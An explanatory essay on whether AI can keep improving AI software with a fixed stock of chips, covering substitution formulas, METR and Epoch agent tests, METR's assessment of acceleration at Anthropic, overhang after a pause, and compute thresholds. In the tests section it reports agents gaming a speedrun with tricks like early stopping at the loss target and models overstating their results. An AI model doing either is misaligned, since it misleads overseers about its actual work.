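The appendix also suggests, more hopefully, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs only because they were trying to improve large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Software could then keep improving quickly, but only if research shifted toward those methods.

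### How far labour can replace experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Experiments already take most of the leading developers' research compute. If the stock of chips is fixed, running more of these systems leaves fewer chips for experiments.

Better software eases this conflict by reducing the number of chips needed to run AI systems. If each copy of a model needs half as many chips, a developer can run twice as many copies or use the spare chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that this creates a second feedback loop, which could produce an acceleration even if the first loop is too weak to do so alone. But extra copies are useful only if they can make progress without many more experiments.

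*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute means the chips that run experiments, and labour includes the work of AI systems. With the same chips, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55).

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can replace compute moderately well. Economists often use a more general one:

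speed = (0.55 × labour^p + 0.45 × compute^p)^(1/p)

A higher p means that labour is a better substitute for compute, and Greenblatt's formula is the case where p approaches 0. The table keeps compute at 1 and shows how much faster progress becomes:

| How well labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Badly (p = −1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Moderately (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 | 13 |
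| Well (p = 0.5) | 4.8 | 35 |

If labour is a poor substitute for compute, progress can become at most about 2.2 times as fast, however many AI systems join the research. A shortage of chips is much less of an obstacle if labour is a good substitute.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute by looking at how the mix of the two changed with their relative prices. If developers use much more labour when compute becomes relatively expensive, labour must be a fairly good substitute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

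Nobody knows whether trials have to grow along with final training runs. If they do, a developer that gets ten times the chips may not be able to run any more useful trials than before, and its chip count will greatly overstate the growth in its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

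Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who have written about self-improving AI for Forethought, are more optimistic. They think small experiments, better data and better judgement may be enough to keep software improving.

Small experiments become more useful as software improves. If a trial model of a given capability needs a tenth of the compute it used to, the same chips can train ten times as many. This helps if researchers need trial models to reach a certain capability, but not if an idea's benefit appears only in runs that use at least a certain amount of compute.

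AI systems could also improve data without many large trials. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pre-training text may be a one-time gain, but that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good exercises for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them.

Anthropic compared its models' judgement with that of human researchers by looking at decisions each made about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better than the researchers' 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. A system that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them, but this comparison doesn't show how many fewer.

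### Tests with limited hardware

Two tests in 2026 gave AI systems a limited budget for research, and the systems achieved little in either.

METR ran the first on the NanoGPT speedrun, and began by estimating how much human labor progress takes. Two leading contestants said six of their records, which sped up training by a total of 9.8%, had taken them about 140 hours. From this and other evidence, METR estimated that each 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

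That cost seems to have stayed about the same as people kept finding improvements on this fixed hardware, cutting the record from three minutes to a minute and a half. They didn't need much compute either. The two contestants each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said that ideas, not compute, had been the bottleneck. This supports Davidson and Eth, but only for a tiny model that trains in under two minutes. A trial at the scale of the largest models can cost millions of dollars.

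METR then had AI agents try to beat a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100s for its trials and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the agent. METR calculated each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people would achieve the same speedup as the agent. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves a larger speedup than people would.

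GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If each 1% speedup costs $10,000 when people do the work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $14,400, and if it costs only $1,000, the horizon is $120.

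The agents found a few improvements cheaply and then ran out of good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that the second feedback loop, from cheaper AI labour to better training methods, is currently weak. The contest's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's was worth keeping. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target. Trials accounted for 70% to 90% of most agents' spending. METR thinks the agents ran them wastefully, but doubts that agents that chose their trials better would have found much more.

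The second test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), required a new idea. Epoch AI challenged models to match a training method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

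This is a single invention, and a model that failed to find it might find another. Both tests also excluded people, who could have steered the agents away from bad ideas. Neither test let an agent use its discoveries to train a better successor, so they measured only the effect of AI on research rather than the whole feedback loop.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Inside AI companies, people work with the models and have far more compute, but their stock of hardware doesn't stay fixed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed an unusually high score for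 one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Neither statement separates AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

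The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

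Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The estimate of 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

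*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to a fixed stock of chips.

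If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour much more than twofold, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress must have become more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the speed-up, Cotra estimates that software progress became two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, labour must then have risen by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra guesses that labour has now risen about 10-fold, and it would have to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

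That calculation attributes the whole increase in software progress to labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably increased its experimental compute too, because researchers who can test several times as many ideas have a good use for more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experimental compute rise by the same factor, experimental compute accounts for 45% of the increase in speed on a log scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

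Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives and has not counted them. If the inference is right, Anthropic's recent pace is much weaker evidence of what AI could do on fixed hardware. Under the formula, tripling both labour and experimental compute would triple the speed of software progress, while tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast.

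## What happens if efficient software arrives when chips are plentiful

When a developer finishes a powerful AI system, the number of copies people can run depends on how many chips already exist. If chips are plentiful, people can soon run very many copies, which AI Impacts thinks might amplify the impact of human-level AI. The first systems would stay rare if chips were still expensive.

Deep learning makes large numbers of copies much more likely, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026). According to a reply on AI Impacts' blog, a single training run could create a capability nobody had before and let anyone with the model's parameters run many copies.

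### Counting the copies

A model with N parameters takes about 6 × N × D operations to train on D tokens. If training lasts T seconds, the cluster does 6 × N × D / T operations a second. Writing one token takes about 2 × N operations, so at the same utilisation the cluster can write

(6 × N × D / T) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D / T tokens a second

The number of parameters cancels out because a larger model requires more chips both to run each copy and to train in the same time.

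Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The cluster can then generate about 5 million tokens a second, enough to run 100,000 copies of the model, each generating 50 tokens a second, far faster than people read.

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, arrived at about a million copies. The post assumes that each H100 can write about 2,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, and that Meta trained this model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. The cluster could therefore write 48 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each.

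The post's figure is much higher because the cluster was very large for that model. Training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 24,000 H100s could do in about eight days at 40% utilisation. If Meta had used the whole cluster for 100 days to train a bigger model on the same text, the model would have been about 13 times larger. The cluster could then have run about 90,000 copies of it, close to the figure from the formula.

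Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than in training because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) assumes that OpenAI's chips reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed for 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic when serving customers. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, that equals 10% to 60% of the 16-bit rating, compared with about 40% in training. At those rates, the cluster could run 25,000 to 150,000 copies.

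Long contexts reduce the number of copies further. Epoch AI estimates that the output of Blackwell chips falls 40-fold when requests grow from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A reduction that large would leave the cluster with only about 600 to 4,000 copies. That range is probably too low for agents, because the estimate assumes that the chips process all 128,000 tokens again for every 1,000 they generate, while an agent that keeps its cache needs most of them processed only once.

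The first powerful systems could also need a lot of computation for each task. devrandom suggests that a group of weaker models might reach human level before any single model does, though the group would need more hardware. If matching one person took 100 copies working together, a cluster running 100,000 copies would have only 1,000 such groups. In an extreme case, human-level AI would at first be rare even though chips were plentiful, as in AI Impacts' alternative.

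More efficient software increases the number of copies that can run only if each copy needs less computing power. A method that needs a tenth of the text shortens training but doesn't change how many copies a cluster can run, whereas one that needs a tenth of the parameters lets the cluster run ten times as many. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough for human-level AI. If he is right, the world could run tens of millions of such systems on existing chips, since manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

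### What that many copies could do

To compare AI copies with people, Epoch AI estimates how many tokens correspond to a day's work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Alternatively, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

Our cluster generates about 450 billion tokens in 24 hours. That matches the daily work of 1.9 million people if we measure by thinking speed, or 56,000 to 560,000 people if we measure by software tasks.

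For OpenAI in 2025, the same analysis estimates 19 trillion tokens a day and about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by Carlsmith's estimate for the brain gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees, because its models can do only some of what people do.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. *Counting AGIs* compares adding 100 million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, to doubling the US workforce.

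When a new model arrives, millions of copies of slightly weaker models are therefore already running. Most of the chips are in use, so the new copies largely replace old ones, and the change may be modest if the new model is only a little better. The original worry applies most to a big jump in capability, which a much more efficient training method, for example, could produce.

devrandom thinks a million human-level copies could together amount to a superintelligence. Their parameters are identical, so developers can give all of them whatever one has learned, and each can understand what the others write. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that identical copies share the same blind spots. Another noted that organisations get more done than individuals but aren't much smarter, and that combining many GPT-4s had not produced anything like a GPT-7.

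These objections are weaker for work that the copies can divide up and check, such as searching for a bug or a proof. Other work has to happen in sequence. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* finds that limits on parallel work could delay very rapid progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Copies that do AI research would also compete with their own experiments for chips.

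### Could a pause lead to a jump?

The supply of chips also matters in arguments about pausing AI development. Suppose governments ban large training runs for some years while manufacturers keep making better chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the ban ends, developers could immediately train much larger models with better methods. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of capability, and everyone else would have less time to adapt. Some people conclude that a pause could be worse than steady progress.

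Chip performance per dollar has been growing 49% a year. At that rate, a billion dollars would buy 3.3 times as much compute after a three-year pause. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* gave a figure of 64 times, which is far too high. It assumes that Nvidia would release three new generations of chips during the pause, each four times as good as the last.

But developers could also keep buying more chips. If the pause applied only to training, they could still sell access to existing models, which already takes about half of OpenAI's compute. A developer whose stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, as fast as chip sales have grown recently, would have 16 times as much compute after three years.

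We can roughly estimate the jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming, as before, that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points and that software improves 1.7-fold a year. Without a pause, training compute would grow fivefold a year.

| What grows during the three years | Training compute available | Software gain | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only performance per dollar | 3.3-fold | None | 8 |
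| The developer's stock of chips | 16-fold | None | 18 |
| Its stock of chips and its software | 16-fold | 4.9-fold | 28 |
| Everything, with no pause | 125-fold | 4.9-fold | 42 |

If chips and software both kept improving, the developer could make two years' worth of progress in the few months a training run takes, but it would still be about a year behind where it would have been without the pause. A six-month pause would create a much smaller jump, since chip purchases at the recent pace would add only about three points.

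The table assumes that the developer can use all its new chips and ideas at once, which is doubtful. Teams learn from doing successively larger runs, and a team returning after three years would have missed several of them. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that the benefits of the best algorithms appear only in large runs. If so, software would improve more slowly during the pause.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, the post that prompted the example of the three chip generations, argues that a pause would slow chip production too, because it would make every ingredient of AI progress less valuable. Companies would invest less in chips, research and data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of that work has to be done in sequence, so it could take nearly as long after the pause as it would have without one.

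The post adds that a jump makes a pause harmful only if developers use up the accumulated hardware much faster than they would otherwise have passed through the same levels of capability, which is a fairly demanding condition. If passing through those levels would have taken two years without a pause, and catching up after one also takes two years, safety researchers lose no time with powerful models. And if dangerous AI would have arrived during the pause, the delay is a direct benefit.

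How much chip investment would fall depends on what the pause covers and how long it lasts. Final training runs use only a small share of developers' compute, so banning the largest ones would directly remove little demand. But companies also buy chips because they expect better models to bring in more revenue, and a long pause would weaken that expectation. Most chip production would probably survive a short pause on training alone, but not a long one that also covered research.

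### Looking for jumps in other technologies

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs for historical cases of overhang. The graphs came from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of technological progress. A matching case would show a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend because an important input had kept improving.

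The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend.

The capacity of optical cables did return to its trend after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next design needed three improvements to work together. US Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was a promising candidate because industry in general advanced a lot in those years. But Americans drank less afterwards than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly became cheaper to make.

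AI Impacts concludes that after a temporary ban, AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. Governments tend to extend such bans or replace them with other rules. For example, scientists halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines followed the next year. Investors and talented people may also leave a field while a ban lasts.

The search is useful but weak evidence, because very few technologies have been through a ban that ended completely. None of its cases resembles a ban on improving a product that companies can still sell to hundreds of millions of people. In the land speed case, jet engines kept improving because racing cars were a negligible part of their market. But AI developers are among the main buyers of AI chips, so a pause could also slow improvements in chips.

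The way a pause ends also matters. A ban could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival country makes an alarming advance. To avoid a sudden jump in training compute, AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of causes that superintelligence might prevent. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do harm. A brief pause leaves little time for chips to accumulate. But the developer would already have a finished model and the hardware to run many thousands of copies, so the pause would hold only if nobody started them.

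### Compute thresholds that loosen over time

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a now-revoked US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. As software improves, developers can build more capable models without crossing these thresholds.

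Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold of 10^25. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls 3-fold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 with 10^25 FLOP about three and a half years after its July 2025 release. At 16-fold, the lower of the two headline figures in Aaron Scher's analysis for MIRI, it would take about 17 months, and at 60-fold, less than a year.

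The high rates describe catching up to existing capabilities, so they are the right ones for estimating how soon a small developer can reproduce a capability that already worries regulators.

Developers have other ways to stay under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using an unusually large amount of compute at inference. None of the thresholds it examines applies to inference, so a model below the threshold can use as much inference compute as its user will pay for. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

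As software improves, regulators would have to lower a compute threshold to keep it at the same level of capability. If software improves threefold a year, 10^25 FLOP would have to become about 4 × 10^23 after three years. But growing compute is already pushing more models over the existing thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators who want to supervise only a handful of leading developers would therefore have to raise the threshold, which would exempt still more capable models.

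The European Commission can revise its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours such quick revisions but notes that experts would still have to choose the new number. Estimates of software progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so the experts' number could easily be wrong by a factor of 20 within a year.

### Limiting research as well as chips

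If better software undermines limits on compute, governments could try to limit the software too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit both. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

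Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That already exceeds the monitoring limit, but the owner might escape notice. If software improved threefold a year, then in five years the same chips could train a model as good as one that takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods, more than twice GPT-4's training compute. If software improved 16-fold a year, this would take two years.

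The draft therefore restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues worry about both steady improvement and sudden advances such as the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed to about a seventh. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning could need far less compute.

They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, points out that controls on people would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already does a significant part of it.

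How much a research ban would add to a limit on training runs depends on why software improves. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, limiting training runs would also slow the search for better algorithms, and the threefold rate would not continue. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method could run on one gaming card, limiting training runs would do little to stop it, and stopping it would depend almost entirely on controlling the research.

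The draft agreement lets people keep using existing AI systems, so the chips stay in place. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could break the agreement and quickly begin a large training run. If the chips and the factories that make them were dismantled, starting such a run could take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use. The draft relies instead on monitoring and on other countries stepping in before the run is finished.
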